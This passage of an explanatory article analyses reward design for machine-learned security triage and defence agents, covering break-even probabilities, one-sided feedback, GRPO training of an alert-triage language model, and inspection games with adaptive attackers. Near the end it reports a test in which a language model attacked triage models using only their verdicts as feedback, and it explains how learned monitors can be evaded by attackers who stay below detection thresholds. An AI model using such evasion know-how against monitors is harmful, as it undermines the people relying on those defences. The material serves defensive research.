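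Rare attacks also make training harder. Phan and colleagues update their agent after every 4,096 decisions. If only one in 10,000 decisions involved an attack, about two in three batches of that size would contain none, and a system would learn from those batches that allowing is always right.

Even much more common events can cause this problem. In *Adaptive ABAC Policy Learning*, Karimi, Abdelhakim and Joshi (2021) trained a system to grant or refuse access requests and tested it on two years of real requests from Amazon employees. Its best error rate was 5.8%, which they call very impressive because a conventional classifier with full information had a 5.5% error rate. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), a survey, notes that Amazon granted more than 90% of these requests and warns that such data bias a model towards granting. The rarer answer makes up 5.79% of the cases, according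 to OpenML's *amazon_employee_access* (2022), a catalogue entry for the data, so a system that granted every request would also have had a 5.8% error rate.

This doesn't prove that the system granted every request, since it may have refused some correctly and others wrongly. It did learn properly on some artificial data, where its error rate fell as low as 2%. But its error rate on the Amazon data doesn't show whether it learned anything more than to grant every request.

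Measures of workload have the same weakness. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a system that dismisses every alert sends no work to analysts and misses every attack. It also reports the share of dismissed alerts that are benign, as a guide to whether dismissals are reliable. If 100 in a million alerts are attacks, a system that dismisses them all scores 99.99% on that measure.

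A reward function is likely to favour letting things through if it rewards each correct decision on harmless activity and nearly all the activity in the training set is harmless. Before training, a designer can use the reward weights and the attack rate to calculate what a system that always allows activity would earn. If that total is close to the maximum, missed threats will have almost no effect on the score.

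### Complaints come from one side

A reward that depends on reports reliably captures only false alarms. People complain when the system wrongly blocks them, but people it rightly lets through have no reason to write in, and neither do attackers it blocks. Attackers it lets through try to go unnoticed.

Karimi and colleagues designed their system to learn from the owners of devices in a smart home. The system earns +1 if an owner agrees with its decision and −1 if the owner disagrees. Owners usually respond only when they disagree, so the system counts silence as agreement.

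Let r be the share of wrongly granted requests that an owner notices and reports. Granting a request that the owner would have refused earns −1 with probability r and +1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − 2r. If owners report fewer than half of these mistakes, the system earns a positive reward on average for making them. If people always complain when the system wrongly refuses them, g is 2, h is 2r, and the break-even probability is 1/(1 + r).

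If owners notice every mistake (r = 1), the system grants a request when the chance that the owner would have refused it is below 0.5. If they notice one mistake in ten (r = 0.1), that threshold rises to 0.91, so the system would grant a request even when there was a 90% chance that the owner would have refused it. The published experiments don't test the effect of unnoticed mistakes, because they checked every decision against a recorded answer, which amounts to r = 1. Karimi and colleagues do suggest refusing access to sensitive functions by default while the system learns.

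Theorists call a version of this problem "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a learner who can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, and who can't then sell it. In the formal version, from *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner sees the true answer only after predicting "1". Alert triage works much the same way if "1" means escalating an alert, because analysts investigate only the alerts they receive, not the ones the system closes.

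*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that whatever a learner can learn in the easiest standard setting, with full feedback, it can also learn when it gets feedback only on the items it inspects. But it has to inspect some items that it would otherwise let through. For a triage system, that means sending analysts some alerts that look harmless, which a penalty for each review discourages.

"Selective labels" is a broader term for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court can't learn whether that person would have committed another crime if released.

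Insurers learn the truth only about the claims they investigate, which is the reverse of the bail problem in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates most likely to be fraudulent. The model could settle permanently on wrong estimates because the insurer gathered no evidence about the claims it rated low. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with a higher chance of picking those more likely to be fraudulent, the model appeared to learn the right values.

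Collecting more data of the same kind won't solve this problem. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) studied payment systems that approve, review or block transactions, and proved that past data alone can't bound the current error rate of automated decisions. Without some assumption about how fast fraud changes, the same records are consistent with error rates of both 0% and 100%. Deng's method combines such an assumption with random audits.

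Bad labels can mislead a capable model too. In one task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), an AI agent has to find couriers who steal orders, using a history whose labels are reliable in only one direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra relied on those labels, caught none of the 78 targets, and acted against one courier who was not a target. The prompt had recommended the labels, so the result is better evidence about the labels than about the model's judgement.

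People respond to one-sided feedback much as learning systems do. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, the maintainers add an exclusion that makes it ignore a particular program or account. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Each exclusion may well have been sensible, but false alarms prompt people to add exclusions, while nobody sees the missed attacks that would give them a reason to remove one. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) warns that automating this feedback loop could create blind spots that attackers control.

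A reader can find this fault in a specification by checking what reward the system gets when no feedback arrives. If missing feedback counts as a correct decision, or if the training data leave out unreported cases, the system will earn full reward whenever it lets through an intrusion that nobody reports.

### Rewards written by a language model

Choosing weights is tedious, and some researchers now use a language model to do it. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They worked in the Cyberwheel simulator, with a network of 15 machines. The defender can place a decoy machine, remove one or do nothing.

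Human experts had written the existing reward function, which gave the defender a penalty of 20 for placing a decoy, a large penalty for disruption, and no penalty for doing nothing. When asked to make the defender more proactive, Claude wrote a function that gave a reward of 20 for placing a decoy and a penalty of 5 for doing nothing. After a further request, it wrote a second version that gave a penalty of 5 for either placing a decoy or doing nothing.

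Mukherjee and colleagues also asked for "aggressive" and "stealthy" versions of the attacker. Claude responded by changing the value of each attack step, which counts against the defender if the target is real and for the defender if it is a decoy.

| Attacker's action | Expert values | "Aggressive" | "Stealthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to another machine | 10 | 40, then 15 per step | 5, then 20 per step |
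| Doing the final damage | 50 | 150, then 50 per step | 15, then 50 per step |

The attacker follows the same script in all three versions, which differ only in how much its actions reduce the defender's reward. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a defender trained on the stealthy values may treat the attack as minor, place fewer decoys and more often do nothing.

The measurements support this only in part. The first proactive defender placed fewer decoys against the stealthy attacker, in 35.1% of its actions compared with 39.5% against the aggressive one. The second placed more against the stealthy attacker, in 34.2% of its actions compared with 22.4%. The recurring values may explain some of this. A stealthy move to another machine carries a smaller penalty at first, but after seven steps its total penalty equals that of an aggressive move, and from then on it is larger.

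The rewards that Claude wrote were not worse overall, either. Mukherjee and colleagues ran 50 test episodes for each pairing and measured for how many steps the defender held off the final damage in 95% of them. The second proactive defender held out for 18 steps with the stealthy values and 15 with the aggressive values, compared with 13 and 10 for the expert-designed defender. The expert-designed defender did better only with the expert values, at 15 steps compared with 11.

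The risk arises when a model turns adjectives in the prompt into penalties. "Stealthy" describes how hard an attack is to notice, but Claude gave stealthy attacks a lower immediate penalty, even though a quiet attack that encrypts a server does as much damage as a noisy one. A designer can catch this by comparing the penalties for the same outcome under each description. Here the immediate penalty for the final damage is 50, 150 or 15, depending on a word in the prompt.

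## Changing the reward: what three experiments found

The natural way to fix a reward function that favours letting things through is to change its numbers and train again. Three studies from 2026 tried versions of this on a model that triages alerts, agents that detect ransomware and agents that defend a network. In one study, a larger penalty for missed threats had roughly the effect that the break-even formula predicts, but in another it had very little effect. In the third, a reward with one simple condition worked better than the kind of detailed penalties that researchers usually design.

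### Training a triage model

Canale's simulated company has a complete record of which events belong to an attack, which real logs rarely provide. The company runs 23 services on 166 machines and has 35 sources of log data. Canale inserted 26 types of attack, such as stolen sessions, software built from unreviewed code and bulk copying of user data. Harmless look-alikes, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an incident, make the attacks harder to pick out. Detection rules flag suspicious events, and a scoring step combines them into the alerts that the model triages.

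This experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open 4-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a single graphics card. Canale trained it in two stages. The first was supervised learning, which trains the model to reproduce the right answer to each alert. The second was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same alert and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Canale used the reward with a break-even probability of 0.4.

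The training data were 1,208 alerts from ten simulator runs, 57% of them from attacks. GRPO then used 320 prompts, with eight answers to each.

In the first version of the experiment, the model saw every attack type in training. Canale tested it on 345 alerts, 186 of them from attacks, taken from three new runs of the simulator. Before any training, the model closed 84.4% of the attack alerts. Supervised training reduced that to 26.9% (50 alerts), and GRPO reduced it further to 15.6% (29 alerts). After GRPO, the model still closed 96.9% of the harmless alerts, compared with 98.1% before. Judged on these results alone, the reward would look like a good one.

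Attackers also use methods that a model has not seen, so Canale trained another version without the ten attack types written last. Four of those ten raise alerts that reach the model, and these four supplied 83 test alerts. Every GRPO run started from the model trained with one supervised pass through the data.

| Training | Familiar attacks closed (of 170) | Held-out attacks closed (of 83) | Harmless alerts closed (of 159) |
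|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| GRPO, run 1 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| GRPO, run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% |
| GRPO, run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| GRPO, run 2 with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% |
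| GRPO, run 3 with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% |

All six GRPO runs closed more attack alerts than the model they started from, on both familiar and held-out types. After a second supervised pass, the model instead closed fewer attack alerts, and it closed almost as many harmless ones as before. The comparison isn't quite even, because the second pass went through all the training alerts again, while GRPO learned from only a few dozen.

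A single type of attack also produced 56 of the 83 held-out alerts. Engineers at the simulated company can use emergency access, known as "break-glass", during an incident, and the attack is using it when there is no incident. The model closed 25 of these 56 alerts after one supervised pass and 10 after two. The GRPO runs with the original reward closed between 41 and 55.

The model's instructions list engineers using break-glass during incidents as an example of legitimate activity that looks suspicious. A model trained without the attack probably saw break-glass alerts only in harmless cases, so it may have learned to close them.

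The starting model closed 5 of the other 27 held-out alerts. GRPO run 1 closed at least 16 of them, but run 2 closed at most 6. The range of 43% to 86% is therefore better evidence about one confusing attack than about unfamiliar attacks in general.

The improvement in the first version is similarly uncertain because it comes from a single training run. The two supervised models already differed a great deal before GRPO. On the 170 familiar alerts, the first must have closed at least 34 (20%), while the second closed 10.6%. That gap is nearly as large as the improvement after GRPO.

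### Whether the model learned the break-even

Canale suggests that the reward explains the extra closures, because the model's estimated probability of an attack is most likely to fall below the break-even of 0.4 when the attack is unfamiliar. The experiment couldn't test this hypothesis directly. GRPO also brought wrongful closures of mostly familiar attacks into a similar range in both versions, down from 27% to 16% in one and up from 11% to between 14% and 34% in the other. That would fit a model settling at the point its reward favours.

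The test results don't fit this explanation very well, though. Compared with its starting model, GRPO run 1 closed 39 more familiar attack alerts and 15 more harmless ones. Closing an attack alert earns at least 1.5 points less than either alternative, and closing a harmless one earns at most 1.5 more. The extra closures therefore lost at least 58.5 points and gained at most 22.5. Four of the other five runs also lost more than they gained on this measure, and run 2 roughly broke even. A model that had learned to maximise its reward on new alerts would not lose points this way.

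Another likely cause is that the model had very little to learn from. GRPO compares the answers within each group of eight, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. After supervised training, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run contained any difference in score, so a handful of unusual alerts could have had a large effect on the model.

### Why a five-fold penalty changed so little

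Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 lowers the break-even to about 0.15, so the model should have closed far fewer attacks. Canale repeated runs 2 and 3, changing only that penalty. The share of held-out attacks that the model closed fell from 56.6% to 43.4% in run 2 but rose from 67.5% to 69.9% in run 3. The share of familiar attacks it closed barely changed.

This is partly because GRPO rescales the rewards before using them. For each answer, it calculates an "advantage", which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

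Suppose the model writes eight answers to an attack alert, and six of them choose review while two close it. Review earns +0.5. If closing earns −1, and the reward for citing evidence is the same for all eight answers, then

average = (6 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1)) / 8 = 0.125

standard deviation = √((6 × 0.375² + 2 × 1.125²) / 8) = 0.65

advantage of closing = (−1 − 0.125) / 0.65 = −1.73

If closing earns −5 instead,

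average = (6 × 0.5 + 2 × (−5)) / 8 = −0.875

standard deviation = √((6 × 1.375² + 2 × 4.125²) / 8) = 2.38

advantage of closing = (−5 + 0.875) / 2.38 = −1.73

The larger penalty moves the closures further from the average, but it widens the spread by the same factor, so dividing by the spread cancels the effect. The advantage of review is +0.58 in both cases. Some versions of the standard deviation divide by seven instead of eight, as Canale's example appears to. The advantage of closing would then be −1.62 in both cases.

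The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains at least three different scores. For example, one answer might close the alert, two might choose review, and five might earn +1 by calling it malicious.

| Answer | Advantage with a penalty of 1 | Advantage with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close | −2.50 | −2.63 |
| Review | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| Call malicious | +0.58 | +0.45 |

Even here, training discourages closing about as strongly as before. The main change is that it now slightly encourages review instead of slightly discouraging it.

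The rescaling also changes the break-even probability. For each alert, the model gives a group of eight answers, each of which either closes the alert or sends it to review. On an attack, closing earns 1.5 less than review, or 5.5 less with the larger penalty. On a harmless alert, it earns 1 more. After rescaling, in a group with two closures and six reviews, the advantage for closing is 2.31 lower than for review if the alert is an attack and 2.31 higher if it is harmless. Because these differences are the same size, training on alerts that look alike to the model favours closing whenever fewer than half of them are attacks, so the break-even probability is 0.5 whatever penalty the designer chose.

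Groups with three scores complicate this, but a designer who calculated 0.15 from the reward table would still be badly wrong about what the training was doing.

Canale concludes that a proper test would have to change which outcome earns the higher reward, not the size of the penalty for a closure. The arithmetic suggests two other options, which Canale did not try. One is to subtract the average without dividing, which leaves closing at −1.125 with the small penalty and −4.125 with the large one. The other is to include each attack alert in training several times. With five copies of every attack alert, the break-even in the example above would fall from 0.5 to 1/6, even with the rescaling.

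### Detecting ransomware with two rewards

The ransomware experiment was much simpler, because every program was either ransomware or harmless and the agent had only two answers. Ferdous and colleagues described each program by 103 measurements of its behaviour, such as how many files it renamed and which network connections it tried to make. They compared a symmetric reward, which had a break-even of 0.5, with an asymmetric one, which had a break-even of 0.33.

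The researchers trained four algorithms with each of the two rewards and each of four discount factors. They divided the 2,000 programs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then rotated the parts so that each was used once for testing. They repeated this with three random seeds, for a total of 4 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 480 training runs.

According to the paper's abstract, the asymmetric reward reduced the share of missed ransomware by 43% on average across all configurations. According to its discussion, false alarms rose by only 0.20 percentage points. The tables show that both figures come from one configuration, with one algorithm, one discount factor and one seed, and that the average reduction across all configurations was smaller. In that one configuration, missed ransomware fell from 14 in 1,000 to 8, and false alarms rose from 7 in 1,000 to 9. Another table gives 13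 misses for the same symmetric run, which would make the reduction 38%.

| Algorithm | Missed with symmetric reward | Missed with asymmetric reward | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.38% | 1.06% | 23% |
| DDQN | 2.00% | 1.35% | 33% |
| PPO | 3.92% | 2.50% | 36% |
| A2C | 4.73% | 3.96% | 16% |
| All four | 3.01% | 2.22% | 26% |

DQN and DDQN estimate how much reward each action will bring, while PPO and A2C adjust the probability of each action directly. All four missed less ransomware with the asymmetric reward, and the differences are statistically significant. These results support the main finding, but a reduction of about a quarter summarises them more fairly than 43%.

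The algorithm mattered more than the reward. DQN with the symmetric reward missed about a third as much ransomware as A2C with the asymmetric one.

The false alarms also look worse across all three seeds of the best configuration, DDQN with a discount factor of 0.1. Over three test rounds, with 3,000 ransomware results and 3,000 harmless ones in total, changing the reward reduced missed ransomware from 40 to 26 and raised false alarms from 20 to 36. That is 14 fewer misses for 16 more false alarms, compared with six fewer misses for two more false alarms in the highlighted seed. Most organisations would still accept the exchange, because missed ransomware does more harm than a false alarm.

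These numbers are small because few of the programs were hard to classify. The best agents were right about 99% of the time with either reward. Lowering the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.33 changes the best answer only for programs whose probability of being ransomware lies between those two values, and the dataset seems to have had few of them.

### What a balanced dataset leaves untested

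Half of the programs were ransomware, so the experiment greatly understates how many false alarms the asymmetric reward would add in use for each extra piece of ransomware caught. Suppose an organisation checks 100,000 programs and 1% of them are ransomware. At the rates for the three seeds, the asymmetric reward would reduce missed ransomware from about 13 to 9 and raise false alarms from 660 to 1,188. Each additional piece of ransomware caught would add about 113 false alarms, compared with about one in the experiment. The change might still be worth the money, but only if somebody has time to look at the extra alarms.

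The balanced data also helped the agents learn, because each agent saw ransomware about 5,000 times in a run of 10,000 steps. Ferdous and colleagues acknowledge that the two rewards might compare differently on unbalanced data.

The experiment also did not test unfamiliar ransomware. The samples came from 30 families and were split without regard to family, so almost every family would have appeared in both training and testing. Ferdous and colleagues kept a ransomware sample only if at least 45 antivirus engines had flagged it as malicious. This makes the labels reliable, but it leaves out the new and obscure samples that a detector is most likely to miss.

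### Rewarding a clean network

Agents that defend networks usually train on detailed penalties. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) describe the standard penalties for CAGE 2, the public competition whose network MiniCAGE reproduces. The defender loses between 0.1 and 1 when the attacker gains administrator control of a machine, depending on the machine's importance. It loses 10 when the attacker disrupts the critical operational server, and 1 when it restores a machine. The researchers found that training is sensitive to the size of the penalties and to their relative values.

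The same three researchers, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, later tested whether all this detail helps. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026) compares "dense" rewards, which score almost every situation, with "sparse" ones, which are zero except in one or two situations. The tests used MiniCAGE and a simpler simulator called Yawning Titan, in which the attacker enters a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. It attacks in 90% of steps, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The researchers trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting, and tested each over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

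Agents with different rewards can't be compared by their rewards, so Bates and colleagues needed a separate measure. They also noticed that simulators usually count compromised machines only at the end of each step. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the record shows no attack. Their ground-truth score for step t is

score(t) = max(machines compromised during step t, machines compromised at the end of step t)

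If the attacker holds two machines and takes a third, but the defender restores the third before the step ends, the usual count is two and the ground-truth score is three. A lower score is better. The table shows the average score over all five network sizes and for the largest network alone.

| Reward | Points in each step | All networks | 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network and total loss | +1 if the attacker holds no machine, −1 if the attacker holds all of them | 2.0 | 6.6 |
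| Clean network | +1 if the attacker holds no machine | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| Detailed penalties | −1 per compromised machine, with penalties for most of the defender's actions | 6.2 | 16.1 |
| Machine count | −1 per compromised machine | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Total loss | −1 if the attacker holds every machine | 10.3 | 26.8 |

(One of the underlying figures must be a misprint, since it gives an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five. The overall average of 6.2 implies that it should be about 1.65.)

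The total-loss reward did worst because a defender can lose 49 of 50 machines without any penalty. When the attacker moved first in each step, agents trained this way had an average episode reward of 0.0, the highest possible, while the attacker held 9.3 machines on average. Total losses also become rare as a defender improves, which leaves it less to learn from.

The poor results of the two dense rewards are harder to explain. The machine-count reward has no penalties for intervening, yet it did no better than the detailed one, so such penalties cannot be the only cause. An agent that maximised the machine-count reward would keep the number of compromised machines as low as possible, which is almost exactly what the score measures. Yet the agents trained on it let the attacker hold about three times as many machines as those trained on the best sparse reward. A break-even calculation would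 not have revealed this problem, because it describes the best policy for a given reward, not whether training will find that policy.

Bates and colleagues argue that a sparse reward works if it matches the goal and the agent encounters it often. Every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so an agent with the clean-network reward can earn points from the first step. Losing one machine stops the points just as losing all of them does. Bates and colleagues used default settings for all training, so some tuning might have improved results with the dense rewards.

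The result held when DQN replaced PPO. The two clean-network rewards scored 1.1 and 1.5, and the other three scored between 3.8 and 6.0. However, the result depends on who moves first. When the attacker moved first, all 25 agents trained with each clean-network reward reached the best possible score on the 50-machine network, and no agent trained with the other rewards did.

When the order was random, which is closer to reality, agents trained with the clean-network reward averaged 27 compromised machines out of 50. Adding the penalty for total loss reduced that to 18, and agents trained with the other three rewards averaged between 31 and 33. But the best single agent from each of the clean-network rewards scored 0.94, so training many agents and keeping the best would have made a very large difference.

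### More attacks on the critical server

MiniCAGE gave a less one-sided result. Its network has three parts, and the attacker has to get through the users' machines and then the company's servers to reach the operational server. Bates and colleagues tested four rewards, leaving out the machine count. The clean-network reward scored 1.29, the version with an added penalty for attacks on the operational server scored 1.35, and the standard CAGE 2 penalties scored 1.41. The reward that penalised only attacks on that server was again the worst, at 2.77.

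Agents trained on the clean-network reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 times for agents trained on the standard penalties. This is unsurprising because, once the attacker has moved beyond the users' machines, the agent earns nothing whether or not the operational server is disrupted. It then has no reason to defend that server in particular.

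However, the attacker gained administrator control in the two more sensitive parts of the network only 1.6 times per episode, compared with 29.9 under the standard penalties. Bates and colleagues consider this the better policy because it mostly confines the attacker to users' machines.

Whether they are right depends on the server. The clean-network agents allowed 0.25 more disruptions per episode and about 28 fewer takeovers, so their policy is better unless one disruption does as much harm as 113 takeovers. The standard penalties treat one disruption as equal to between 10 and 100 takeovers, depending on the machine. The clean-network agents did better by that measure, but a factory that stops when the server stops might reasonably give disruptions much more weight.

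The standard penalties also did better in the worst 5% of episodes, scoring 2.02, compared with 3.11 for the clean-network reward and 2.93 for the version with the added penalty. That added penalty was only 1 point, no more than the agent earned for a single clean step, so a larger one might have protected the server better.

The clean-network agents restored machines less often than those trained on the standard penalties, even though their reward didn't penalise restoring them, so blocking too much is less of a concern in these results than it might seem. But the ground-truth score ignores disruption, so an agent in Yawning Titan could restore machines constantly without affecting its score.

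A larger difficulty is that this reward depends on knowing which machines the attacker controls, and that information is fully available only in a simulator. On a real network, the agent would be rewarded for having no detected compromises, so it could earn the same reward when its sensors missed the attacker. This reward should therefore be used in a simulator.

### Choosing a reward and checking that it works

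A designer should first work out the break-even probability, then follow a few example rewards through the training algorithm by hand. The calculation for eight answers takes a few minutes, and it would have shown before any training that a five-fold penalty was unlikely to do much. Any algorithm that rescales rewards separately for each alert has this problem. Rescaling across a large mixed batch of attacks and harmless alerts avoids it, because dividing every reward by the same number preserves their ratios.

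If the true state is available in training, a reward for the desired outcome is a sensible starting point and much easier to check than a long list of penalties. Anything the organisation must not lose needs its own penalty, large enough to outweigh the points an agent can earn elsewhere. None of the three studies tested a clean-network reward with such a penalty, so a designer would have to count attacks on the critical asset separately.

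Comparing one training run before a change to the reward with one run after it is not enough to tell whether the change helped. Canale's first three GRPO runs used the same reward and starting model, but the resulting models closed between 57% and 86% of the held-out attack alerts. A designer who got 86% before changing the reward and 57% after would probably credit the change for the improvement, even if it had done nothing.

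The task may not need reinforcement learning. When past alerts have reliable labels and each decision is independent, supervised training is simpler, and in Canale's experiment a second pass of supervised training did better on held-out attacks than any of the GRPO runs. In the ransomware study by Ferdous and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning did better. Their DQN agents missed 1.38% of the ransomware on average, even with the symmetric reward, while the best conventional classifier missed 2.47% despite a five-fold weight on misses. Since the results differ, a designer with labelled data could try both methods.

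## Attackers who adapt to what the system allows

Tuning a reward to past attacks means assuming that future attacks will come in the same proportions. Attackers have no reason to keep to those proportions and will move to whatever gets through.

Suppose that 90% of the past attacks on an organisation were of kind A and the other 10% were of kind B. The system blocks activity that looks like A, which stops 95% of those attacks. It only monitors activity that looks like B, and analysts stop 20% of those attacks in time. The share of all attacks stopped is

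0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875

or 87.5%. If attackers shift until half of the attacks are of kind B, the share falls to 57.5%. If they all switch to B, it falls to 20%. The system makes the same decisions as before, and on the old data it still stops 87.5%.

Retraining on the new attacks may not help. Suppose attacks used to make up 1% of the activity that looks like B. If every attacker switches to B and the total number of attacks stays the same, B attacks increase tenfold and make up about 9% of that activity. The retrained system would still let them through, because 9% is below the break-even probability of 0.25 in the first invented reward.

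If the share had started at 5%, it would rise to about 34%, and the retrained system would block B. But the new data would contain no attacks of kind A, so a system trained only on those data would learn to let A through, and the attackers could go back to it. The example also assumes that the new data include the B attacks that nobody stopped, but many of these will be missing or labelled harmless.

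### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since at least the 1960s. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying rules that they would profit from breaking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications including arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion.

Suppose an attacker gains 4 from each attempt that gets through and loses 1 from each attempt that the system blocks, perhaps because the block exposes a stolen password that the attacker paid for. If the system blocks a share q of the attempts, the attacker's average gain per attempt is

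4 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 4 − 5q

The attacker's expected profit per attempt is zero at q = 0.8, so the system has to block at least 80% of attempts to deter this attacker. If it blocks 60%, the attacker gains 40 × 4 = 160 and loses 60 over 100 attempts, a profit of 1 per attempt, and carries on. If it blocks 85%, the attacker gains 15 × 4 = 60 and loses 85, a loss of 0.25 per attempt. An attacker who weighs gains against losses would give up or go elsewhere.

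The system in the first example stops 87.5% of past attacks, but that average doesn't matter to attackers, because they choose which kind of attack to use. An attempt of kind A loses them 0.75 on average, while one of kind B gains them 3.

Suppose the security team could shift effort from A to B, losing one percentage point on A for each point gained on B. With both rates at 57.5%, the system would have stopped far fewer of the past attacks. But it would stop 57.5% of attacks whichever kind the attackers chose, while the old arrangement would stop only 20% if they all chose B. The best attack would be worth about 1.1 per attempt instead of 3. Attackers would still gain on average, because deterring them would require stopping 80% of both kinds.

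*Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on verifying formal agreements, adds to the game a "critical time" within which the inspector must detect a violation, and monitoring has a similar deadline.

### What the threshold depends on

For any attacker of this type, the share that the system must block is

gain if let through / (gain if let through + loss if blocked)

This has the same form as the break-even formula, but uses the attacker's gains and losses instead of the defender's. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) write it as the gain divided by the penalty. They measure the penalty from the gain the offender would otherwise have had, so the penalty is 5 in this example.

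| Gain if let through | Loss if blocked | Share the system must block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 50 | 1 | 98% |

A defender seldom knows these numbers, and they differ between attackers. But the table suggests that increasing the attacker's loss from each blocked attempt can be as useful as blocking more attempts. For example, if revoking the account behind each blocked attempt raises that loss from 1 to 4, blocking half of the attempts is enough.

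Persistence doesn't change the threshold. If the system blocks 60% of attempts, an attacker who keeps trying until one gets through will fail 1.5 times on average before succeeding, for a net gain of 2.5. At 85%, the attacker fails about 5.7 times for each success and ends up 1.7 worse off. But an attacker who doesn't mind the losses will eventually get in. Even when the system blocks 85% of attempts, an attacker who makes five has a 56% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

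Automated attempts take little effort, so attackers can keep retrying. Canale tested triage models against a small language model that attacked them with only the verdict as feedback. Of the attacks that a triage model had not already closed without interference, a smaller Gemini model closed 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight (30% when a fixed policy limited what it could close). Gemini 4 closed 17% (8% with the limit). Canale's complete detection system still detected all seven attacks targeted.

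A test with only one attempt would have missed more than half of the smaller model's errors. The result for the complete system is encouraging, but it is based on only seven cases. A system that fails against a third of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of withstanding all seven.

### Why past frequencies don't reveal the threshold

The 80% depends on what the attacker gains and loses, and neither number appears in the defender's reward function or in a record of past attacks. Ishikawa and Fontanari call the underlying mistake the "Robinson Crusoe Fallacy", which they credit to Tsebelis. The mistake is to treat an opponent as part of nature, with a fixed probability of taking each action.

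Training on a fixed probability of attack would not produce the 80%, because the best share to stop is then always none or all, except at the break-even probability, where every share earns the same. If 10% of a group of activities that look alike to the system are attacks, stopping a share q of the group at random earns an average of 0.4 − 1.2q under the first invented reward, which is highest at q = 0. If half are attacks, the average is −2 + 2q, which is highest at q = 1.

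The same assumption undervalues deterrence. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year and the system blocks 60% of them, so 400 get through. A calculation based on past frequencies predicts that raising the block rate to 85% would cut successful attacks by 250, to 150. If all the attackers have the payoffs in the example and respond to them, they stop trying, and successful attacks fall by 400, to zero.

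When a system's blocking drives attackers away, the following year's records contain no attacks. A system retrained on those records learns that blocking brings only false alarms, so it starts to let the activity through, and the attackers come back.

Ishikawa and Fontanari's version of the game produces this cycle. Their inspectors gain by checking only if the share of offenders is above the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching someone. In a security system, the cost of an inspection corresponds to the loss from a false alarm, and the ratio is the break-even probability. When offences are rarer than this, inspectors stop checking and offences increase until they pass the threshold, at which point inspectors return and offences fall. With very large populations, the rates of inspection and offending keep circling around a fixed point.

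The break-even probability therefore also determines how many attacks can hide in a group of similar activities. If a group contains 300 harmless events and the break-even is 0.25, a regularly retrained system will keep letting the whole group through as long as it contains fewer than 100 attacks. With a break-even of 0.05, the most it will let through is 15. Attackers who can control how many attacks they send have a reason to stay just within the limit, although attackers working separately would find that hard to coordinate.

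Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated small populations in which people copy peers who did better. Chance eventually ends the cycle when one of the options dies out. The most worrying result occurs when inspectors are far fewer than the people they check and offences start out too rare to make checking worthwhile. The inspectors stop checking, and the simulation ends with everyone offending, because in this model nobody can return to an option that no one still uses.

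A simulation of people who copy each other is weak evidence about security software, but a learned system that has entirely stopped checking a kind of activity is in a similar position, because it no longer collects the evidence that would make it resume checking.

### Committing to a rate

An inspector can avoid some of this by fixing an inspection rate in advance and keeping to it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018) surveys a family of models built on the same idea, in which the defender commits to a random pattern of protection and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. Organisations have deployed several applications of these models.

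The pattern of reviews has to be random because an attacker can plan around a predictable one. Suppose analysts have time to review the monitored activity on only one of two nights, and the attacker can see whether they have done so. If they always review on the first night, the attacker will wait until the second to strike.

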